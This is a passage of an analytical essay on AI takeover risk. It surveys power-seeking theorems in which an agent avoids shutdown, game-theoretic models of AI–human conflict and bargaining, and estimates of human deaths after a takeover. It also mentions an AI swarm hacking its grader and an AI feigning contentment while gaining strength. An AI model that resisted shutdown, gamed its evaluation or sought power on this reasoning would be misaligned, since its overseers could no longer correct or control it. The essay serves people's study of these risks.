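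A small decision tree shows the idea. An agent can accept shutdown, which leaves it in a state called Off for ever, or it can carry on into Room A. From Room A it can stay put or step into Room B, and it can move between the rooms as often as it likes. Suppose its goal assigns rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three states in some order, and that the agent is patient enough to care mainly about where it ends up. There are six possible goals:

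| Reward for Off | Reward for Room A | Reward for Room B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Accept shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Accept shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Carry on and stay in Room A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Carry on and stay in Room A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Carry on and move to Room B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Carry on and move to Room B |

Even if the agent has no fear of shutdown, four of the six goals favour carrying on, because it can then reach two of the three states. With 99 connected rooms and 100 different rewards, carrying on would be best for 99 per cent of the possible orderings of those rewards.

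Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it with this formula:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is the reward for being there, and V* is the total reward the agent would collect from then on by acting optimally. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count; a patient agent has a γ near 1. The average is over the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot influence. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

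If goals assign each state a random reward between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. Room A has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

The two main theorems extend this to much larger worlds. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates them without most of the mathematical detail. Suppose the futures open to an agent in state A include a copy of those open to it in state B, with only the names of the states changed. The first theorem is that the agent then has at least as much power in A as in B for most goals. The second is that when two actions lead into separate regions and one region contains a copy of the other, entering the larger region is optimal for most goals.

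"Most" has an unusual meaning here. If we start with any belief about the agent's goal and reshuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, at least as many of the reshuffled versions will favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. The table's first row describes an agent that accepts shutdown, and reshuffling its three rewards produces the other five rows.

The theorems are about agents that act optimally, and people do not appear in them. Turner and colleagues connect them to conflict by conjecturing that optimal policies for patient agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They make no claim about when AI might start to seek power on a large scale.

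### Whether trained AIs would have such goals

Thorstad objects that we can learn very little about any actual agent from the reshuffled goals. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more reshuffled goals that favour crime. This does not make Thorstad more likely to rob her, because people do not get their values at random. Neither do AI systems, which developers train, imperfectly, towards particular results.

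The count also depends on how outcomes are divided into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single Off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Then either the danger has an absurdly easy solution, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would not care how many there were. Thorstad prefers the second answer, which implies that the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

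A defender of the original map could say that most goals are about the outside world, so extra computers and factories give an agent options it cares about, while extra sheep do not. That seems right to me about real goals, but it relies on knowing something about what agents want, and the theorems were supposed to work without that.

An AI that would find power useful might still not pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many aims, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. The argument for conflict needs AIs that would seek power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity, and slight misalignment does not produce such AIs. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous AI would have to give far too little weight to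 human disempowerment, or value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh everything people stand to lose.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are completely unknown, the same ignorance Bostrom starts from. According to Thorstad's summary, Gallow finds that such an agent may tend to keep its options open. But disempowering people could close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow concludes that showing agents would seek power in a troubling way requires further assumptions about what they are like and what they want.

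Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a chapter that extends the theory from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn. This helps answer the objection that no real agent is optimal, but it doesn't show which goals training tends to produce.

A stronger reply is that training, though not random, may be more dangerous than a random choice of goals. Developers reward agents for finishing long, difficult tasks. An agent that keeps running, gets access to more systems and gathers more computing power will finish more of them, so training could strengthen the habits that Omohundro described. In the *AI 2027* scenario, this happens to Agent-4. But developers can also reward an AI for accepting shutdown and respecting limits, and Omohundro's claim was only about tendencies that nobody counteracts.

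Thorstad thinks language models give grounds for optimism here. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best available, and it refused, on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. Older examples of goals going wrong, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, mostly involve much simpler systems.

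GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that a model can understand what people want, but weaker evidence about what a model will do during a long task with nobody watching. The swarm in Amodei's account tried to break into the program grading it, although models of that generation could surely have explained why this was wrong. Still, Thorstad is right that no known case, including this one, comes close to disempowering humanity.

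The theorems show that an agent can have reasons to resist shutdown without any human-like will to power, but they cannot establish how likely a trained AI is to have a dangerous goal. Thorstad's main objection is also about that likelihood. It is much weaker against the claim that an AI that was indifferent to people and had a limitless goal would have a reason to disempower them.

### Whether conflict would beat trade

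An indifferent AI might have a reason to take something from people but not find it worthwhile. People trade every day with strangers who do not care about them, and such an AI might trade with people too. Salib and Goldstein (2026) examine this possibility in *AI Rights for Human Safety* as a two-player game between AIs and people.

Their starting point is present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals has every reason to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. If the AI resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side. An AI that can think strategically will foresee this. In the model, each side can therefore attack the other or leave it alone. For people, "attacking" includes shutdown and retraining. Both sides aim to disable the other permanently, because a wounded opponent could strike back. The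 AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and mutual attack is its only *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

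Only the order of the numbers matters, but that order depends on assumptions, most importantly that attacking is much better than defending. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has little more to fear. A peace treaty would not help either, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. A simple right not to be deleted could work with the payoffs above. If that right made obedience worth 1,500 to the AI, it would obey, because rebelling would bring it only 1,000, and people would keep 3,500. But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 to people instead of 5,000, giving the AI the 1,000 it needed would leave them with less than the 3,000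 they would get by ignoring it.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Each deal is small enough for an ordinary court to enforce, and in the model each one gives both sides 3 units. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would have brought:

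| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peaceful trade is now an equilibrium, because a side that expects the other to trade does best by trading. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking than by waiting. Enforceable rights make peace possible and help each side signal that it intends to trade, but they don't guarantee that either will believe the other.

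The sum also leaves out impatience and the risk that trade might end. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more deals were necessary, but if the discount or the risk is large enough, no number of deals is enough. If every deal has a chance q of being the last, the expected total from trade is 3/q, which exceeds the 5,000 from a successful attack only when q is below about 1 in 1,667. Bigger gains from each deal would raise that limit, but an AI that expected people to change the law or build a replacement soon might still prefer to attack.

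Trade also requires people to have something to sell. They could sell resources, but only until the AI had bought what it wanted. In the long run, their work would have to be valuable. Salib and Goldstein argue that it could be, even if AIs were better at everything. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour but charges only $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI searching for prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use its computing power for the search. This principle, called *comparative advantage*, also explains why rich and poor countries trade.

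Whether an AI would benefit from employing people depends on what it is short of. An AI short of chips could benefit, because people do not need AI chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would use less of it by doing the maintenance itself than by employing people to do it. It would also have a reason to take the power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark".

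Some evidence supports the idea that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But all of these traders were human, and all would have lost more than a little by doing without the others. These findings are therefore weak evidence about how an AI would act if it might soon be able to do without people and lose almost nothing.

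Rights could also make AIs stronger, since an AI that can own property can buy computers, influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous, and would not give AIs rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying. They believe the incentive to trade would survive a large increase in AI power, but not an unlimited one. An AI that could defeat people with minimal losses and had no use for human work would have no reason to keep trading. The conquering AI in this argument has a decisive strategic advantage, so it would already be near that limit. Trade protects people most before an AI becomes that powerful.

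### The terms of a settlement

Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI, thinks that a misaligned AI would be more likely to negotiate with people than to fight them. War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some way of dividing those things to fighting. Rational opponents mainly go to war when they disagree about who is stronger, cannot trust each other to keep a deal, or want something that they cannot divide. Barnett sees no good reason to expect these problems between people and AIs. In the forum post *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Barnett (2024) said that an earlier version of Salib and Goldstein's article matched many of Barnett's own thoughts on governing AI.

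Barnett does not treat a settlement as certain, and has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 per cent if transformative AI arrives this century. Barnett also favours faster AI development. The prospect of a settlement supports that position only if the terms would be reasonably good for people.

Salib and Goldstein give a simple example of how to work out the terms. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both sides would therefore prefer any deal that gives them more than 40 per cent each. More generally, if the AI's chance of winning is p and war destroys a share d, the AI expects p(1 − d) from fighting and will refuse any deal that gives it less. The most that people can get is what remains, 1 − p(1 − d). The figures below are illustrative,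 and they assume that the winner takes everything that survives the war:

| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | AI expects from war | People expect from war | Most people could get in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% | 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79.2% | 0.8% | 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2% |

The final row is the most relevant to a conquering AI, which would probably win with more certainty and less destruction. A deal is still better than war for both sides, as Barnett expects, but people get at most 2 per cent of all resources, and only if they bargain well enough to keep all the benefit of avoiding war. If the AI were certain to win without destroying anything, it would gain nothing from a deal. Trade could improve people's position somewhat. If their cooperation were worth another 5 per cent to the AI, they could bargain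 for up to 7 per cent.

People currently control practically everything that such a deal would divide. They would accept the deal because it was better than losing a war, even if it left them far worse off than before the AI existed. So even if Barnett is right that an AI would rather settle than fight, building that AI could still be a terrible mistake.

A small share might not mean poverty. Two per cent of an economy a hundred times larger than today's would be twice today's economy, and Barnett has suggested that people could live well on a very small fraction of future resources. But they would need to eat while that economy was growing, and the AI would have the most use for the same land, energy and materials early in that growth. Farming takes up roughly a third of the world's land today, whereas all eight billion people would occupy only about 4 per cent of it if they lived as close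 together as the people of Bangladesh.

The hardest problem may be keeping a deal in place as the AI grows stronger. An AI with an even chance of winning a war might accept half of all resources this year. If its chance rose to 99 per cent a few years later, it would expect to do much better by fighting and would have a reason to demand new terms. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack early, and the AI would have a reason to seem content while it gained strength. Salib and Goldstein call this a "Thucydides Trap", after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. They expect the gains from trade to overcome it, but those gains depend on people's work remaining valuable.

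A cruder safeguard would be a "dead hand" system that automatically destroyed resources the AI valued if it took over. The AI would then gain less from war, so people could demand a larger share. The system would work only as long as the AI could not find and disable it.

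## Whether people would survive under an AI that had already won

A bargain made with an AI before a takeover might not hold afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book, that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, and that it probably would not have a human sense of honour. If the AI has won and people can no longer enforce anything, whether they live depends on the AI's goals and how much their survival interferes with them.

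Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if an AI took over, about half of the people alive at the time would die. He puts the chance of human extinction in that case at 25 per cent.

The figures also depend on the definitions. Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI turns them into very different people without their informed consent, or if it *uploads* them (copies them into a computer) and they would object on reflection. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover.

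### Three causes of death

An AI might kill people because their deaths would help it win, or keep what it has won. Greenblatt expects more of these deaths if the AI is weak. An AI that could take over easily might not need to kill anyone, whereas one with a doubtful chance of success could improve its odds with a pandemic. Earlier failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely one of them would gain from mass death. But killing people has drawbacks for an AI that still needs human allies. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity. Deaths from Sable's engineered disease would belong in this category, because Sable uses the disease to get its chips and robots.

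Industrial expansion could kill people even if the AI gained nothing from their deaths. An AI in full control of the Earth might build factories, power stations and computers as fast as it could. In the process it might boil the oceans, take living things apart for energy and materials, or eventually dismantle the planet. Greenblatt thinks everyone would die this way if the AI had no reason at all to keep them alive. In the same category he includes cases where the AI kills people who are only mildly in the way, which is roughly what Consensus-1 does at the end of *AI 2027*.

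An AI might also want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it could end up with strong preferences about them. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. He considers this kind of motive unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably settle on something less specific than the state of the people currently alive. He also mentions that an AI might mistreat people to threaten other beings who care about them.

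### Why indifference could be enough

The industrial cause was discussed before Greenblatt's notes. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues for it briefly, using the case of an AI that doesn't care at all about people or any other conscious life. Many readers first think such an AI would leave people alone, since it would have no reason to go out of its way to hurt them.

Soares answers that the living world contains energy, and that an AI could do whatever it wanted a little faster by burning it. He recalls that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he has not checked this for years. Asteroids and the Sun hold far more energy, but an indifferent AI could use the living world as well, as long as it yields more energy than collecting it uses. If the AI did leave plants and animals alone, it might still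 freeze the Earth by enclosing the Sun in a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of machinery that captures a star's whole output.

People would also be a nuisance to the AI because, as Bostrom pointed out, they could build a rival. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them all forever while they tried to evade surveillance.

Soares disagrees with people who find comfort in the fact that humans have not killed all the cows. He argues that cows survive because nobody can yet turn their matter into something more useful than a cow, and that the number of horses fell dramatically once there were cars. The remaining horses are mostly there because some people like them. Soares accepts that an AI that liked having people around would spare them in the same way, but he does not think anyone knows how to build one.

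Of these arguments, the one about burning the living world is the weakest. If Soares's figure is right, burning it would give the AI only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same ground. In a comment on Soares's post, Paul Christiano, who wrote "What failure looks like", calls this gain a rounding error. He thinks climate damage from rapid industrialization is a much more plausible cause of death than either the burning or the Dyson sphere.

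The nuisance argument is better, but it depends on how strong the AI is. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to make it almost certain that people would never seriously inconvenience it. Another commenter on Soares's post imagines several superintelligent police officers for every human, and points out that they would need few resources compared with feeding the humans. An AI that had only narrowly won would not have police like that, so it would have the most reason to fear the survivors.

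### How little it might cost to keep people alive

Greenblatt concludes that to keep people alive, AIs would probably have to give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually obtain, mainly because of delay. An AI would have to slow its expansion while it built shelters and moved people into them, probably for less than a month and very likely for less than a year. Delay matters to an AI that wants to spread through space, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are continually moving out of reach. But the AI would have billions of years to use the galaxies it did reach, and a month is less than a ten-billionth of a billion years.

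Christiano gives a similar estimate in the same comment on Soares's post, between a billionth and a trillionth. He points out that a trillionth of world output is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI had so little else to gain or lose from people, even a faint preference about them could decide whether they survive. Christiano's argument allows for a preference for their deaths as well as for their survival.

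In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky, the best-known opponent of this kind of reasoning, notes that the Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If an AI left a gap in its Dyson sphere to let this light through, it would lose that fraction of the energy it collects. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77. Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. If he gave $77 each to causes picked at random, he would run out of money before funding three billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that.

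This is a good reply to people who think the size of the solar system is enough to protect the Earth. It does not refute Christiano, who says only that an AI that wanted to spare people would need few resources to do so. Yudkowsky agrees with that, since people's bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts in total, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Both sides agree that an AI that didn't want to spare people would let them die and that one that did could save them, but they disagree about how likely an AI is to want this.

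### Where a slight preference might come from

Training is the most direct way an AI could acquire some regard for people. Christiano thinks that preferences form messily, and that an AI could come to care a little about people in many ways, since they built it, dealt with it and were important actors in its world. He doesn't know of any convincing account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it *wouldn't* care at all. Another commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would avoid harming people who already existed, even though it had no wish to create more.

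Soares believes that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that would last as it grew more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share their aims. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement to their book, he and Yudkowsky suspect that the habit of picking up small preferences from one's surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and life in tribes. They also warn that an AI which behaves kindly during training has had few other options, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do once it could remake the world.

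Neither side has much evidence here. Christiano argues from humans, the one highly intelligent species available for study, who do care a little about all sorts of things. But an AI's preferences form in a different way. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to doubt that the human case would carry over, but they don't show that an AI would lack any such concern. Christiano says he can see his estimate falling to 50 per cent, but not to 10.

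An AI might also keep people alive because it expects someone else to reward it for doing so. In the simplest case, it expects to meet aliens one day and thinks some of them might want living humans or dislike dealing with an AI that had killed its makers. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of people's brains and sell them to aliens. But most people would regard what happened to them before the sale as death, and the scans might be stored for a billion years before a buyer appeared.

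A stranger possibility involves trade between parties who never meet. David Matolcsi sets out a concrete version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). It works as follows:

1. Suppose that humanity, or some similar species, succeeds in building an AI that shares its aims, and goes on to settle a large part of the universe.
2. It uses a little of its wealth to run many realistic simulations of worlds like ours, in which an AI is about to take over.
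3. If a simulated AI spares the people in its world and permanently commits itself to leaving them alone, the simulators reward it with ten real planets.
4. If it harms them, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before it commits itself, it gets at most a computer to run on.
5. An AI that takes over in the real world cannot tell whether its own world is a simulation. It therefore has a reason to spare people, in case it is.

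Suppose an AI wants as many planets as possible, and let p be the chance that it is in a simulation. If it spares people, it gains ten planets with probability p and loses the Earth with probability 1 − p, so it should spare them if 10p is greater than 1 − p. That is true whenever p is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. The AI has to commit itself early, before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real, and the commitment then holds even if it later becomes sure that it is.

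Matolcsi counts only the loss of one planet, whereas Greenblatt thinks the main loss would come from delay. A billionth of everything within reach would be worth vastly more than ten planets, so the simulators would have to offer much more. They could perhaps do so, because they would also own a large part of a universe, but the scheme would no longer take only a negligible share of their resources.

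Matolcsi also answers three objections Soares raised in discussion. Soares suspects that humanity's chance of success is so small that too few successful civilisations, or none, would exist to run the simulations. If success needed 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, for example, the odds against it would be about 40 billion trillion to one, and the winners could hardly secure a single star for the losers even by giving up everything they had. Matolcsi thinks the odds are nowhere near that bad, particularly if one counts from 200 years ago, when more could still have gone differently. Soares also objects that the winners would have to guess what an unknown AI wanted, but in the simulations they would offer planets, which the AI could use for almost any purpose. Finally, Soares thinks the winners might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi, who promises to contribute himself,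 replies that a few people who felt strongly about it would be enough.

The scheme is ingenious but requires a lot of the AI, which has to take seriously the idea that it may be in a simulation, expect kind simulators rather than cruel or indifferent ones, and commit itself before it knows whether it is simulated. Greenblatt is relatively hopeful about trade of this kind, but he notes that an AI might not care about it. He also thinks that only a small proportion of other beings would need to offer the AI something in return, so the idea does not depend on aliens or distant descendants being generous on average.

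### How a slight preference could fail

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if the AI cared about people a little, they would be unlikely to enjoy the result, because "caring about people" can mean many things. An AI might want people to get what they want, and grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might build them a small world that satisfied their cruel desires as fully as their kind ones, or govern them forever by the moral views of the 2020s. It might count every animal as a person and create a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. They offer these as examples and expect something stranger, if an AI ever cared at all.

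Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that one preference affects another. People who love nature might still remove mosquitoes and parasites that cause agony if they could. An AI that was fond of people might similarly alter them to suit its other preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the AI would act on a faint preference separately from its others, by setting aside a billionth of the universe for it.

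This is a serious objection to the hope that people would live well, but a less serious one to the hope that they would survive. Most of the worlds on their list contain living people, at least at the start. An AI that cared what people thought of the arrangement could ask them, and a superintelligence would easily understand the answer. The argument that an AI would spare people because doing so would take few resources requires it to care about their actual opinions enough to ask. That is more demanding than requiring it to care about something to do with people, but much less demanding than requiring it to share all their values.

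The AI's preference for sparing people might also be too weak to outweigh what it would have to give up. The commenter on Greenblatt's notes who most strongly doubts that an AI would care describes one that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use for itself. It would lose 8 billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid this. But the part of the universe that the AI could reach contains billions of galaxies, and a typical large galaxy has something like 100 billion stars. If sparing people required giving up a billionth of those stars, this AI would let them die.

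The argument that an AI would spare people because they need so little of what it has works if the AI gives people a fixed *share* of its resources, however vast those are. A person who always gives away 1 per cent of their income likewise gives more after a pay rise. The argument fails if the AI places a fixed value on people and compares this with everything else it could do with a galaxy, just as a person who would pay up to £5 to save a neighbour's tree won't save it for £5,000. Christiano's examples of human generosity don't settle which kind of AI it would be, because nobody has ever had to give up a galaxy to save another species.

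Even an AI with a strong enough preference for keeping people alive might never act on it. People and organisations are bad at looking after priorities that are both tiny and unrelated to the rest of what they do. Greenblatt considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would have the same trouble. John-Clark Levin (2026), in a reply to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong, is more worried about irrational AI. Levin argues that when current systems defy people, it is usually because they have lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona. An AI that took over in such a state would not be calculating how many galaxies it would have to give up to keep people alive.

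If the AI were impatient, valuing next month much less than this one, a month's delay could lose it far more than a billionth of what it wanted. Greenblatt points out that impatience would also make a takeover less attractive to begin with, because much of what the AI stood to gain would lose its value before the AI could get it. An impatient AI would be more willing to accept a deal from people instead.

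An AI could lose much more by sparing people if it were competing with other AIs. A delay of two days would hardly reduce the total that all the AIs could obtain, but an AI that waited could lose much of its share to one that didn't. Each might prefer that people survive but still not dare to slow down. Christiano regards conflict between powerful AIs as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, this danger would largely disappear. Several AIs could also avoid the race by agreeing to divide everything among themselves, though they might not include people in the agreement.

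### A shelter and a living Earth

An AI that cared just enough to keep people alive might still destroy nearly everything around them. Greenblatt imagines one that boils the oceans and ruins the living world while people sit in shelters. Keeping the planet in good condition would take more resources than building the shelters, but he still estimates that it would use less than a billionth of long-run resources. Preserving people only as uploads might take closer to a trillionth.

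| What the AI preserves | Rough cost, as a share of long-run resources | What it means for people |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth, without catastrophic damage | Probably under a billionth | They could go on living where they live now |
| People in shelters | Less than preserving the Earth | They live, but depend entirely on the AI |
| Uploads only | Perhaps a trillionth | Their bodies die, and whether they survive is disputed |

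An AI that gives people a fixed share of its resources might not have to do much more to preserve a living Earth than to keep people in a shelter. An AI that wanted only to avoid killing anyone would have no reason to do more than shelter them. In that case, the forests, the cities and nearly all other animals would be gone, and the survivors would have no power over what happened next.

Matolcsi makes the same distinction when proposing rewards for an AI. An AI that left humanity in peace on Earth would get ten planets, minus a deduction for anyone it killed during the takeover. It would get up to twenty if it also improved the Earth in ways its inhabitants did not object to. It would get two for keeping some free human population alive permanently, or for keeping everyone only as uploads. Matolcsi hopes an AI would read the essay and take these rewards into account.

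A slow decline is also possible. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within roughly 10 to 80 years even if superintelligence arrived smoothly and was somewhat nice. Some might be uploaded without clearly agreeing to it, and others might have to give up their humanity faster than they wanted. People who were safe just after the takeover would not know which of these futures had begun.

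### Putting numbers on survival

Greenblatt first considers whether industrial expansion would kill people. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, from its own preferences or from trade, and an 80 per cent chance that a slight motive would be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, so by his estimates the AI has such a motive, and it is enough, in about 70 per cent of takeovers.

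He then makes the figure slightly more hopeful. He sees perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI cares much more (more than a thousandth), and thinks a motive that strong would probably outweigh impatience or competition. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large proportion of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

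Greenblatt's estimate includes two other routes to extinction. The possibility that the AI actively wants to kill people, or to do something equivalent, adds about 4 per cent. The takeover itself adds about 5 per cent, and would kill around a quarter of people on average if expansion did not wipe everyone out. With the 15 per cent from expansion, the total is 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. The total should be slightly lower because the routes overlap, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs.

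In the other 75 per cent of cases some people survive. Greenblatt estimates that about 35 per cent of people would die in those cases, from fighting, pandemics, environmental damage and so on. The expected proportion of people who die is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

or about half. This is an average over very different futures. It doesn't mean that the most likely result is a world with half its population left.

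The 85 per cent figure affects the answer most, so the table below varies only that figure. It assumes that expansion kills everyone if the AI has no motive to save them, and always leaves some people alive if it has one. These assumptions reproduce Greenblatt's figure of 15 per cent. The table also allows for the overlap between the three routes.

| Chance of at least a slight motive to keep people alive | Chance of extinction after a takeover | Expected share of people who die |
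|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 41% |
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% |
| 12.5% | 89% | 93% |

The last row uses the middle of the range given by the sceptical commenter on Greenblatt's notes. The commenter accepts the structure of the argument but puts the chance of even a little caring at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. This is made up of 1 per cent for preferences left by training, 1 per cent for trade with people in other versions of history where things went well, and 5 to 10 per cent for dealings with aliens. These add up to 7 to 12 per cent, so the stated range is somewhat higher than its parts support. The commenter's main reason is that training precise enough to make an AI value actual people would probably have prevented the takeover. If something of that goal did survive in a conquering AI, it would more likely be a crude imitation, such as simulated humans who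 praise its work all day.

In the first row, about four in ten people would still die even if every conquering AI cared a little about them, because a faint preference would do little to restrain an AI that needed to kill in order to win. The argument that sparing people would take few of the AI's resources is about what happens after the AI is secure, and it gives much less reason to expect people to survive before then.

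Levin reaches a high death toll by a different argument, expecting about 89 per cent of people to die if there is a takeover. Levin thinks a takeover is unlikely to kill only about half of humanity, because people faced with boiling oceans would fight back desperately. Either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Hospitals, power grids and armies also keep deaths low until they fail, after which deaths can rise very suddenly. Levin compares this with plane accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill about half of the passengers.

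The argument is strong for an AI that has to fight for control while people still have working armies. It is weaker once the AI has won completely, since the survivors could be too powerless to be worth killing. Also, the number of people who survive a plane crash depends on its speed and angle, whereas an AI could choose how many people to spare. Some of the disagreement is about categories, since Levin groups extinction with futures in which an AI keeps a tiny number of people as if in a zoo, and Greenblatt would not call those futures extinction.

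All of these percentages are personal judgements. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. One commenter on Soares's post began with a 50 per cent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover, moved to about a third during the discussion, and later edited the original comment to say 20 per cent. No new evidence prompted either change. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes a similar comment about people who offer probabilities of AI catastrophe in general: "They're just giving you their gut feeling."

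Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what anyone does, because a takeover would leave people permanently without power even if everyone survived. Soares also cares more about who controls the long-term future than about whether some people survive in a small part of it. One of Soares's critics in the comments objects that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. If the chance of that is nearer 50 per cent than 99, the critic argues, people who warn about AI should say so, just as climate campaigners shouldn't claim that one missed emissions target will soon kill everyone.

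## Why one can predict that a stronger player wins but not how

Greenblatt's estimates cover what happens after an AI has won. Most people who expect an AI to win admit that they cannot say how. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met a version of this difficulty after publishing "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with a computer-enhanced mind. He wanted to follow it with a story about the first enhanced human, but the editor John Campbell rejected an attempt at something similar, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

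*Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, quotes Vinge's advice that writers keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or senile. Yudkowsky turned this into a rule that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors, because the author has to think of whatever the character thinks of. Authors can cheat a little by giving the hero only puzzles that the hero can solve, hiding the solution in an earlier chapter, or declaring that an idea which merely sounds good works. People who write takeover scenarios have the same freedom, as Yudkowsky and Soares did when they wrote that Sable's engineered disease succeeds.

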